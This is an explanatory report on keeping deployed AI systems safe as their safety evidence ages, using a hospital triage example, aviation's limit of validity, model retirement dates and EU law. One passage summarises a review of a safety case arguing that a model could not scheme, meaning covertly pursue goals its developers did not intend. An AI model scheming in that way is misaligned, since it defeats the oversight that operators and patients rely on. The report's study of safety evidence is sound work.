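# Keeping deployed AI systems safe over long service lives and through model retirements

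## How a deployed AI system's safety evidence goes out of date

An organisation that wants to use AI for serious work normally tests the system for weeks or months, decides that it is safe enough, and then runs it for as long as it stays useful, which can be years. During that time, the people who rely on the system change, the software around it changes, and the company that supplies its central component may withdraw that component several times. Keeping the system safe through these changes is a different job from making it safe at the start. Airlines, car makers and hospital engineers have long done that job for their own machines, but how much of their practice works for AI is less clear and depends on what exactly goes out of date.

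### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is much more than its model, the part that training produces. The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The system also includes prompts (standing instructions in ordinary language), tools (other programs the model can call), data sources, filters that screen inputs or outputs, the serving software that runs the system, and the procedures people follow when they act on the result. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes AI systems as assemblies of models, ordinary software, hardware and human operators.

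In an invented example, a hospital receives a few thousand messages a week from patients and sets up an AI assistant to sort them by urgency, so that a nurse sees the worrying ones first. The hospital is the operator, the organization that puts the system to use and is responsible for it day to day. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the computers of its vendor (the company that makes it) or of a cloud company, and the hospital reaches it over a network. The alternative would be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The hospital's staff wrote a prompt that lists warning signs, gave the model access to each patient's list of medicines, added a filter that sends any mention of chest pain straight to a nurse, and asked the nurses to reread every evening a sample of the messages sorted as "routine". The hospital plans to keep the assistant for ten years, about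 as long as it would expect to keep a scanner.

Each of those parts affects whether a message about a heart attack ends up in the routine pile. If the nurses get busy and stop rereading their sample, the system has changed, even though its software is the same.

### What a safety case claims

Before the hospital switches the assistant on, somebody has to argue that it is safe enough. In many industries that argument takes the form of a safety case. Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating ...". The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The thinking was that a regulator should set the goal and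 the people who build and run the machine should show how they meet it, because they know the machine best.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, set out the usual anatomy. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. For the hospital it might go like this:

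- **Claim:** of the messages that a panel of doctors would call urgent, the assistant marks at least 99 in 100 as urgent.
- **Evidence:** the assistant sorted 5,000 old messages that doctors had already sorted, and it met that mark.
- **Argument:** next year's messages will be like the old ones, and the assistant that runs next year will be the one that sat the test.

The problem is in the last line. The test result will remain an accurate record of what happened on the day of the test. The argument's two assumptions were also true that day, or nearly so, but the test does not ensure that they stay true.

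This is why the definition requires a specific application and environment, and why an AI safety case also needs to specify the exact configuration. Lee and colleagues point out that prompts, tools, retrieved documents and the users' own workflow all strongly affect a model's behaviour, so nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it. If the prompt changes, the old results describe a different system. The use matters just as much. If the hospital let the same assistant reply to patients directly, its excellent sorting record would be no evidence of the quality of its replies.

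A numerical safety requirement can depend on conditions that it doesn't state. Habli and colleagues describe a wildfire-detecting satellite that is required to raise false alarms no more often than the existing alert service, which averaged 52 a month. If the existing service improves, the satellite could fail a "no worse than today" test without having become any worse. Lee and colleagues note that many arguments about AI are comparative in this way, because there is often no settled right answer to measure against. If a hospital justified its assistant as "at least as good as the receptionist", that claim depends on how well the receptionist performs.

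The hospital also cannot simply reuse its vendor's safety case. Developers of the most capable models have begun to write safety cases, but Habli and colleagues observe that these mostly assess whether the model could do great harm in the world at large, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, rather than whether it is safe in a particular place of use. These cases also go out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long such a case is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

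Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for safety cases as a way of regulating is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan. This danger matters for ageing systems because the top claim in Habli and colleagues' template is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life", and owners cannot support that claim with a document they file on the first day and never reopen.

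### Why the evidence ages when the weights do not

A model's weights don't wear out as aircraft wings and car brakes do. They are numbers in a file, and a faithful copy will hold the same numbers in ten years. Hospitals also own plenty of equipment that hardly wears. Wang and Rui, two managers at the equipment-maintenance arm of Sodexo, compared reliability with age in their company's records. They found clear wear-out in some types of medical equipment and none in others, and had too little data to tell for a further group.

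What weakens with time is the connection between the old evidence and the present situation. There are four ways for that to happen.

**The conditions of use change.** Suppose the hospital opens a children's clinic. At the time of the test, children sent 5% of the urgent messages. The assistant missed 4% of the children's urgent messages and 0.5% of the adults', so its overall miss rate was 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%, below the 1% limit. After the clinic opens, children send 30% of the urgent messages, and the overall miss rate rises to 0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 0.5%, or about 1.6%. The claim that the assistant meets the limit is now false, even though its miss rate for each group hasn't changed.

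**The running system changes.** Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with hosted models, whose owners may update them without the operator's control or even knowledge. Changing a single setting can also make test evidence out of date. Many test plans fix the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is, at a low value so that results are easier to repeat. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that the company, which makes the Claude models, removed this setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. A request that still includes it now gets an error. An operator that ran its tests at a low temperature and then moves to the new interface has evidence about a configuration it can no longer run there.

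**Attackers and users learn new things to do with a deployed AI system.** 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, describes the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor released in about 2011. In early 2025, US authorities discovered that it contained a backdoor through which an outsider might run commands on the device. The weakness was in the design, so new knowledge alone was enough to make earlier evidence of the monitor's safety out of date. AI systems are more exposed to this problem than most machines because their makers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.

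**Operators can lose the means to repair a model.** An operator can sometimes correct a model's repeated mistakes by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the operator's own examples. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI withdraws the base models. An operator that finds a fault in its fine-tuned model in February 2027 could therefore keep using the model but could not retrain it through that service.

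Freezing the whole system, as aviation does, only partly solves the problem. Operators have limited control over whether a hosted model changes. A hospital might be able to freeze an open-weight model on its own computers, but its safety evidence could still go out of date for other reasons, such as the opening of the children's clinic. Attackers also have longer to study a frozen system, and nobody is repairing it. Updating allows repairs, but each update invalidates some of the evidence from the last round of testing. Much of the work of maintenance is deciding, repeatedly, whether to freeze the system or update it.

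### How long things last

Other industries had to learn maintenance because their products last. In June 2024, the average retirement age was 25.5 years for single-aisle airliners and 24.2 for wide-bodied ones, according to ISTAT Jetrader (2024), a magazine for aircraft traders. IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, put the average age of aircraft in service at 15.1 years. A study of vehicles in Great Britain, summarised in LSE's *Battery-powered electric vehicles now match petrol and diesel counterparts for longevity* (2025), found an average lifespan of 18.4 years for battery cars and a similar lifespan for petrol cars. The average light vehicle on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025).

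Hospital equipment often stays in use longer than its official life. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Lifecycle Guidance for Medical Imaging Equipment in Canada* (2013) gives a CT or MRI scanner 8 years under heavy use and 12 under light use, and sets a maximum of 15 for any imaging device. More than a third of Canada's CT and MRI scanners were over ten years old in 2022/23, the latest year with data, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Canada still lags globally on DI* (2026). In the American hospitals that Wang and Rui studied, equipment stayed in use 2.3 times as long, on average, as the American Hospital Association's estimates. The exact ratio deserves some caution because their employer makes its money maintaining old equipment and the estimates seem to be meant more for accounting than for engineering, but the direction agrees with the Canadian figures.

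Anthropic and OpenAI publish retirement dates for their hosted models, and the names of many snapshots (fixed versions of a model) contain a date, so anyone can estimate how long each one lasts. Retirement here means the date from which the model is no longer available. The Claude dates are for the platforms that Anthropic operates.

| Model | Snapshot date | Retirement date | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
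| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |

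The dates support a range of one to two and a half years for a model's service life, compared with fifteen to twenty-five years for a car or an airliner. They are not enough to show that service lives are getting shorter. The two longest-lived models are from 2024, but so is a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on Anthropic's list, from October of that year, that lasted only 12 months.

Hospitals already face a milder form of this mismatch between how long equipment stays in use and how long its software is supported. TechTarget quotes an FBI notice which says that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while its software may have a life cycle as short as a couple of months. But a scanner keeps working after its maker declares its "end of life", and the hospital can buy parts from another supplier. Wang and Rui advise hospitals to be skeptical of such declarations because the maker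 has an interest in selling a new machine. If a hospital relies on a hosted AI model, however, its requests start to fail on the retirement date, and it has no copy of the weights to take to another provider.

Over ten years, the hospital's message sorter will need its first model and then eight replacements if each model lasts 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. It would need nine replacements if each model lasted 12 months, and only four if each lasted 29 months. These are best-case figures, because they assume that the hospital adopts each model on the day of its snapshot. If it spends three months on testing first, a 14-month model gives it 11 months of service, and the number of replacements rises from eight to ten. The hospital also has to choose each model without knowing how long it will be available. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's only commitment for Claude Fable 5.2, one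 of the newest models on its list, is a tentative one not to retire it before 9 November 2027, eleven months away.

A hospital that must change its model every year or so has a regular occasion to test again, while the owner of a fifteen-year-old scanner may never retest it. The newer model may well be better, too. But retirement brings safety risks of its own, as Anthropic acknowledges on the same page where it gives capacity for new models as its reason for retiring old ones. Changing the model also doesn't update the rest of the system. The prompt with its list of warning signs, the chest-pain filter and the nurses' evening routine can all stay the same through ten years of model changes, even though each was suited to a model that was retired long ago.

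The order of the hospital's work matters. Before signing a contract, while it still has bargaining power, it should decide how long it can rely on its evidence and agree with the vendor on who has to do what, and for how many years. Once the assistant is running, someone has to watch for changes in the messages and in the right answers to them, and check that the system in service is still the one that passed the test. Updates will need approval and a safe way to install them. Some faults will need fixing before the next update, which requires a way to correct every copy in use, at this hospital and any other that runs the same design. The hospital will then go through about eight changes of model, and perhaps a period when it has to manage without vendor support. Finally, it will switch the assistant off, and the nurses will sort the messages some other way.

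## Setting how long the safety evidence may be relied on

A validity period is the time, or amount of use, for which an operator may rely on the evidence in a safety case without renewing it. The hospital has to choose one for its message sorter. AI has no standard method for doing this, but aviation does. Under a US rule that took effect in 2011, engineers use the evidence they hold to set a limit on how long airlines may fly each design of large airliner.

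### The limit of validity in aviation

Every flight pressurises an airliner's cabin and then releases the pressure. The repeated load slowly cracks the metal, a process called fatigue. Inspectors can usually find a single crack before it becomes dangerous. In widespread fatigue damage, the structure has cracks in many places at once, such as along a row of rivet holes, and no longer has the strength that the regulations require. These cracks are at first too small to find reliably, but they can then join up and grow so fast that the structure fails before the next inspection.

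In April 1988, a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Aging Airplane Program* (2010). Airlines already had to give that model extra inspections because of its age. But the FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) explains that those inspections included no special search for cracks in many places at once. Safety depended on engineers' assumption that such cracks would make the skin flap open and release the pressure safely, making the damage obvious, and nobody was checking that assumption.

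After the accident, the FAA issued about 100 orders addressing widespread fatigue damage in various aircraft, and about a quarter of them were too urgent to wait for public comment. Workers often found the cracks by luck, such as while stripping paint. The FAA concluded that more inspection would not solve the problem and that each design needed a limit. Its draft called this an "operational limit". Boeing and others objected that the limit applied to what engineers knew about the structure, so the final rule calls it the limit of validity of the engineering data behind the maintenance program.

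The manufacturer sets the limit in four steps:

1. It picks a candidate limit, in flights or flying hours, using the age of the fleet, earlier fatigue tests and sometimes economics.
2. It lists the parts of the structure that could crack in many places at once, and records why it included or excluded each part.
3. It evaluates each of those parts. Where existing data do not settle the matter, it estimates when half the fleet would have widespread damage if nobody intervened. Test evidence and analysis are compulsory. Service records and inspections of dismantled old aircraft count as well, where they exist.
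4. It fixes the final limit, along with any inspections and replacements that an aircraft needs to reach it safely.

By the time half the fleet has the damage, it is far too late to act, so engineers divide that number of flights by a safety factor. In the FAA's example, the factor is 2 if inspectors can reliably find the cracks and 3 if they can't. Suppose that half the fleet would have widespread damage in a certain joint by 90,000 flights. Airlines would have to replace the joint by 45,000 flights if inspections are reliable, and by 30,000 if they aren't. The manufacturer can also choose between a low limit that needs no extra maintenance and a higher one that needs a lot. The FAA accepts either if the evidence supports it.

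An aircraft that reaches its limit has to stop flying, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. If the manufacturer has not provided a limit, the regulations in *14 CFR Part 121* set a default, which for the Airbus A319 is 48,000 flights or 60,000 hours. At five flights a day, reaching the flight limit would take about 26 years.

Several airlines opposed the rule. American Airlines, among others, pointed out that no catastrophic accident since Aloha had been directly attributable to widespread fatigue damage. Lynden Air Cargo predicted that owners would spend less on maintaining an aircraft that was 1,000 hours from being scrapped. The FAA replied that airlines had always planned retirements and had generally maintained their aircraft safely until then. It expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement over 20 years, at a cost of about $3.8 million. It counted the benefit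 as fewer emergency orders, which ground aircraft without warning.

Anyone may apply to extend a limit, but the applicant must show that widespread damage will not occur before the new limit, and years of trouble-free flying are not enough on their own. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) classes an extension as a major design change. The work is likely to include another fatigue test on a full-scale airframe, so the FAA suggests allowing about four years. Airlines may start flying a new design before its fatigue test is complete, but no aircraft may make more than half the number of flights simulated so far on the test airframe.

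### How AI evidence ages differently

Fatigue builds up with use, and the FAA considers widespread damage certain if an aircraft flies for long enough without intervention. Engineers can anticipate the damage by using a test rig to put an airframe through its flights faster than any airline could. AI safety evidence does not become less reliable with use in this way. The hospital's evidence could fail the night after the test because the vendor changed the model, or it could hold for three years in which nothing relevant happens. Accelerated testing can't predict which will happen, because nobody can test the assistant on next year's messages.

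Renewal also works differently for AI. An old aircraft wing's risk keeps rising even after it passes an inspection, but if the hospital retests its assistant and it passes, the safety evidence is as strong as it was originally. A series of short, renewable limits therefore makes more sense for AI than a single lifetime limit.

Counting use instead of time would give strange results. The hospital tested its assistant on 5,000 messages, so the rule for new aircraft designs would let it process only 2,500, about a week's work. However, the amount of use does matter for rare faults, which even a recent test can miss if it is too small. If the assistant never confused two patients in those 5,000 messages, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials gives a 95% upper bound) implies that it could still do so as often as once in about 1,700 messages, or nearly twice a week at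 3,000 messages a week.

Other parts of the aviation method apply well to AI systems. The limit covers one specified configuration. It takes effect when existing knowledge no longer covers continued use, even if nothing has broken. It is set earlier where inspection is unreliable, and extending it requires the same standard of proof as setting it.

### From assumptions to triggers

For an AI system, the equivalent of listing the parts that could crack is listing the assumptions behind each safety claim. For each assumption, the operator names an observation that would void it, which becomes a trigger for re-validation (testing the system again to show that the safety case still holds). If no observation would reliably reveal that an assumption had failed, the operator sets a date instead. The hospital's list for its claim about urgent messages might look like this:

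| Assumption | Observation that would void it | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| The model is the snapshot that passed the test | The vendor announces a change, or the service reports a different version | Repeats the whole test |
| The prompt, filter and medicines list are the same as in the test | Somebody edits one of them | Repeats the tests that the edit could affect |
| Children send few of the urgent messages | Their share reaches 7% | Tests again with more children's messages |
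| Nurses reread a sample every evening | They miss three evenings in a month | Has nurses read every "routine" message until sampling resumes |
| Doctors' view of what is urgent is the same | The hospital adopts new clinical guidance | Asks doctors to sort the test messages again |
| Patients describe their symptoms in much the same way | None that is fully reliable | Tests again by a fixed date |
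| Nobody has found a new way to mislead the assistant | None that is fully reliable | Tests again by a fixed date |

The 7% comes from the earlier children's clinic example, in which the assistant missed 4% of children's urgent messages and 0.5% of adults'. If children send a share p of the urgent messages, the overall miss rate is 0.5% + 3.5% × p, which reaches the 1% limit when p is one seventh, or about 14%. Halving that share, as engineers do for a joint they can inspect, gives 7% and leaves time to test again while the claim is still true. The share was already 5% in the original test, so a short count could pass 7% by chance, and the hospital should count over a month or more to avoid false alarms.

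Monitoring for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the right answers, may catch some of the problems covered by a date in the last two rows. It won't catch all of them, so the hospital still needs the date.

When a trigger fires, somebody has to decide how much to retest. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how aviation handles this for the software tools used to certify aircraft software. If nothing has changed, the tool's approval stands. If only the tool's environment has changed, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant works out which evidence still applies and renews the rest. A change matters if it affects what the tool's output contributes to safety, whatever its size. By that standard, a one-word edit to the hospital's list of warning signs could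 require more testing than a move to new servers.

Zietsman wants every document that governs an AI system, including its prompt, to state which events invalidate it, when it expires if none of them occur, and who is responsible for renewing it. His claim that no existing AI rules require this deserves some caution, because he is promoting his own framework. But the three items take little time to write down, and naming the person responsible matters as much as the other two, because an event that nobody is assigned to watch for is unlikely to lead to a retest.

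### What AI developers commit to

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* contains the most detailed published discussion of how long an AI safety case lasts. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to do such harm, and that tests had shown Gemini fell short.

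According to the reviewers, DeepMind extended this conclusion to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. They objected that this boundary was informal and not based on measurable criteria. Their deeper worry was that AI developers work hard to add some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on, because agents are more useful when they understand their situation, and chatbots are more useful when they can work out what people are thinking. If the product plan is likely to invalidate the evidence, four months could be too long. The reviewers want a safety case to state which model versions, uses and capability levels it covers, what would trigger a new evaluation, and how operating data will feed back into the case.

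The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a deployment or had published it only as research. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. It came out in April 2026, eleven months after DeepMind's paper and long after the four months had ended. To influence a decision about a system whose evidence lasts four months, outside reviewers need to start before the system is released.

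Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the problem to how AI safety researchers adopted safety cases. In older industries, engineers start a safety case during development and maintain it until the system is taken out of service. Much of the AI work concentrates on the decision to deploy, and rests the case for safety on testers having found nothing seriously wrong with the model. Engineers base the case for an aircraft engine largely on its design, with tests as only one part. This difference affects how long the evidence can be relied on, because a design argument gives the operator a list of things that must stay true, while a clean test result gives hardly any indication of which change would overturn it.

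Companies' safety policies vary in how they handle expiry. METR, which evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies on severe risks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on triggers. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and repeats the full assessment for a later version if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that a warning should come before a model reaches that level between assessments. This safety margin serves the same purpose as aviation's factors of 2 and 3, though Google gives no number for it.

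Under an earlier wording, Google might update a safety case "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised this for giving too little detail on what would make an update necessary. The 2026 text is more specific about changes in the model. Google also says it learns from monitoring after release, but a change in who uses the model would not by itself meet its two conditions for a new assessment.

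Anthropic relies more on set time intervals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that the company committed in February 2026 to publish a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also provides for external review of these reports.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines dates with triggers. It is voluntary, and these provisions apply only to the most advanced models. A company that signs it agrees to state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, which is close to the list that Zietsman says nobody requires. The company must update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously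 undermined those reasons, such as a serious incident or a material change in how people use the model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for a model that has not changed since the last report. The example of the children's clinic shows why an operator should not copy that exception.

All these commitments, like the vendors' safety cases, concern severe harm to society, so a hospital can learn from their timing but still has to renew its own evidence.

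### How often to check

For assumptions that an operator cannot observe directly, a simple formula shows what a given interval between checks achieves. Let r be the average number of invalidating changes per year and T the number of years between checks. The evidence is sound immediately after a check, and the chance that it is still sound a time t later is e^(−rt). Averaging that over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the evidence is sound. The rest of the time it is void:

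**void share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)**

When rT is small, this is roughly rT/2, because a change arrives, on average, halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed until the second.

| Invalidating changes | Yearly checks | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 21% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| One a year | 37% | 21% | 12% | 4% |
| Two a year | 57% | 37% | 21% | 8% |

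With one change every two years, the safety evidence is void for an average of 78 days a year if the hospital checks yearly, and 22 days if it checks quarterly. The operator can also decide how much void time to accept and work out the check interval from that. At the same rate of change, the hospital would have to check about every ten weeks to keep void time at about 5%.

Once the safety evidence is void, the hospital no longer has grounds for saying that the system is safe, even though it may still be sorting messages well.

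The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, that every check finds every invalidating change, and that the check restores validity immediately. The assumption that checks find every change is the least realistic. Suppose each quarterly check uses 300 urgent messages and raises an alarm at five or more misses. After the children's clinic opens, the true miss rate is about 1.6%, so the hospital should expect about five misses in 300. By chance, it will see fewer than five about half the time, and no alarm will be raised. If each check finds only half of the invalidating changes, quarterly checks leave the evidence void for 16% of the time instead of 6%. The 16% figure still assumes a fresh sample for each check. If the hospital reused its 5,000 old messages, repeating the test would never reveal that more children were writing in.

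If the hospital takes a month to correct a problem and keeps the assistant running in the meantime, the void share rises by about another four percentage points, assuming one change every two years.

The hardest number to obtain is r. Aviation has decades of fatigue tests and fleet records, but an operator of a new AI system will have to guess. A sensible approach is to start with a pessimistic guess, check often in the first year, record every change that would have voided the evidence, and lengthen the interval only if the record supports it.

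### Expiry by date and expiry by trigger

A trigger can take effect on the day of a change and requires little work until then. But it works only if somebody has anticipated the change and is watching for it. The engineers who expected the 737's skin to flap open, for example, had no reason to look for hidden cracks. The vendor of a hosted model may also change it without telling the operator, in which case a trigger that depends on the vendor's notice will not fire. Because a trigger creates work, the people responsible also have some incentive not to notice it.

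A fixed expiry date triggers a retest even if nobody has noticed a change. But it offers no protection between a change and that date, and it makes operators retest systems that are still fine. If systems nearly always pass, people may also stop taking the retest seriously.

Operators should use both scheduled checks and triggers, and let the evidence lapse at whichever comes first. The table shows their combined effect. Suppose the hospital checks quarterly and, on average, two changes a year invalidate its evidence. The evidence is then void 21% of the time. If triggers catch three out of four of those changes immediately, the quarterly checks have to find only one every two years, and the evidence is void 6% of the time. Without triggers, the hospital would have to check about every three weeks to get the same result.

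*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes making this combination a legal requirement. A regulator or other certifying body would issue a digital certificate for one deployment, defined by its model, data, permitted actions, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use. The certificate would have an expiry date, and the issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, drift in the model or a change in the law. Insurers and hospitals could check its status automatically. The proposal is a blueprint, and Saparning acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of an aircraft's airworthiness certificate today. The expiry date would be difficult to choose, because the FAA can ask a manufacturer for a fatigue test, but an AI regulator would have to rely on an estimate of r, which nobody has yet measured well.

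The hospital should also decide in advance what happens when the evidence expires. For example, the assistant could keep running while nurses read every message it marks as routine. An airline can ground an airliner that reaches its limit and use another, but if the hospital has no other way to sort messages, its managers will be tempted to approve an extension without retesting. The hospital must also start the retest early enough to finish before the evidence expires, which means halfway through if a full retest takes three months and the evidence is valid for six. It should not accept six months without reported problems as a substitute for the test, because a patient whose urgent message was marked routine may have gone to another hospital, and the first one may never hear of it.

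## Fixing who must maintain the system, and for how long

Renewing a safety case requires access to the model and knowledge of both the system's design and how people use it. A single organisation rarely has all three. Suppose the hospital had bought its message sorter from a product maker instead of building it. The model's vendor could change or withdraw the model, the product maker would know the design and hold the original test results, and only the hospital would know that it had opened a children's clinic. Each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the consequences of a change.

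The hospital needs to settle these duties before it signs a contract. In the European Union, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act already assign some of them, namely monitoring, record-keeping and security repair, but neither requires a vendor to keep a hosted model available.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties for "high-risk" systems on the provider. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. The hospital in the example would probably be both provider and deployer, because it wrote the prompt, connected the medicines list and switched the assistant on. If it had bought a finished product, the product's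 maker would be the provider.

A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as it does the triage of emergency patients, or because it belongs to a product that already needs outside safety approval, as many medical devices do. The message sorter might qualify either way. Describing it as an efficiency tool would not necessarily exempt it, because under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health.

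The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

*Article 72*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the current text of the Act's rules on monitoring a system after it goes on the market. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation, but the effort may be in proportion to the risk. A maker of medical devices can add the AI monitoring to its existing plan if patients are equally well protected.

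The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the first high-risk rules start. The template was going to be binding, but the July amendments made it voluntary so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations. As a result, different providers' plans may be hard to compare.

Article 72 is unusual in setting a duty that lasts as long as the system does. Its weakness is that much of the data "may be provided by deployers". Without that data, the product maker would not know that a nurse had moved a message from "routine" to "urgent", or that the patient had gone to intensive care. Article 26 tells deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, which leaves a lot to their judgement. A contract can be more exact. For example, the hospital could agree to send the product maker a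 monthly count of children's messages and a record of every message a nurse reclassified.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its model to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendments added breaches of this duty to the list of offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The article does not specify how many years the supplier must keep providing this help.

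Article 25 also covers an operator that turns an ordinary product into a high-risk one. If the hospital bought a general office assistant and used it to sort patients' messages, the hospital would become the provider. The original provider would have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital should check the terms of use for such a restriction before it builds anything.

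### How long the records last

Under Article 18, a provider must keep the technical documentation, its quality management records and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The duty therefore ends at about the time the hospital plans to switch off its assistant, after ten years of use. If the hospital keeps using the assistant for twelve years, the duty does not cover the last two.

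The provider keeps these documents for national authorities, and Article 18 does not give an operator that bought the system a right to a copy. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes, each member state decides how the documents remain available.

Logs, the automatic records of what a system did, can be deleted much sooner. The law firm Taylor Wessing puts the minimum retention period at six months. Suppose the hospital tests its assistant once a year and finds a fault that began ten months earlier. The logs from the first four of those months may be gone, leaving the hospital unable to find the patients whose messages the assistant sorted wrongly in that period. An operator should therefore keep logs for longer than the time between its tests, as far as privacy law allows, and keep its own copy of the documents until well after it stops using the system.

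### The reward for leaving an old system alone

Many systems already in service when the high-risk rules start will not have to meet them. Under the amended Article 111, a system that went on the market or into service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption never expires for most systems, but providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Act's bans on certain practices apply to all systems regardless of age (AI Act Service Desk, 2025).

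The exemption applies to a design, so it also covers units the maker has not yet sold. According to the preamble to the July amendments, a maker that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could therefore buy a product in 2033 that has never had to meet the high-risk requirements, because the maker sold the first unit in November 2027.

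This gives operators and makers a reason not to improve their systems. Suppose a private hospital switches on its message sorter in October 2027 and later opens the children's clinic, which pushes the miss rate for urgent messages above the 1% limit in its safety case. A newer model might bring the rate back down, but replacing the model could well count as a significant change of design. The hospital would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system complies. If it changes nothing, it avoids that work, but the miss rate stays above the limit. The amendment does not define how big a change has to be to count as significant, so a cautious lawyer might advise against smaller repairs too.

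The exemption has some justification, since operators bought these systems lawfully, the standards the systems would have to meet are late, and a hospital facing a sudden deadline might switch off a system that works well. Other law, such as the rules on medical devices, still applies. But the exemption removes the duty to renew evidence for the systems whose evidence is oldest. The FAA took the opposite approach in 2011, when it applied limits of validity to airliners that were already flying.

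How long the exemption lasts in practice depends on the model. If the hospital used a hosted model with a life of 14 months, it would have to replace the model and could keep its exemption only until about the end of 2028. If it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it could stay exempt until 2037. If it counted as a public authority, it would have to comply by August 2030 whichever model it used. Private operators of open-weight models therefore have the strongest incentive to change nothing, because no vendor forces them to test again.

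The Act's separate rule for general-purpose models has a firm date. It applies from 2 August 2027 to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This will make little difference to customers of Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of the seven hosted models whose service lives appear in the first section have snapshot dates before August 2025, and all four will have retired by mid-January 2027. The date matters more for open-weight models, which people can keep using for as long as they like.

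### The support period in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) comes closer to setting how long a product must be maintained. It covers most software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must set a support period during which they deal with security vulnerabilities in the product and its components.

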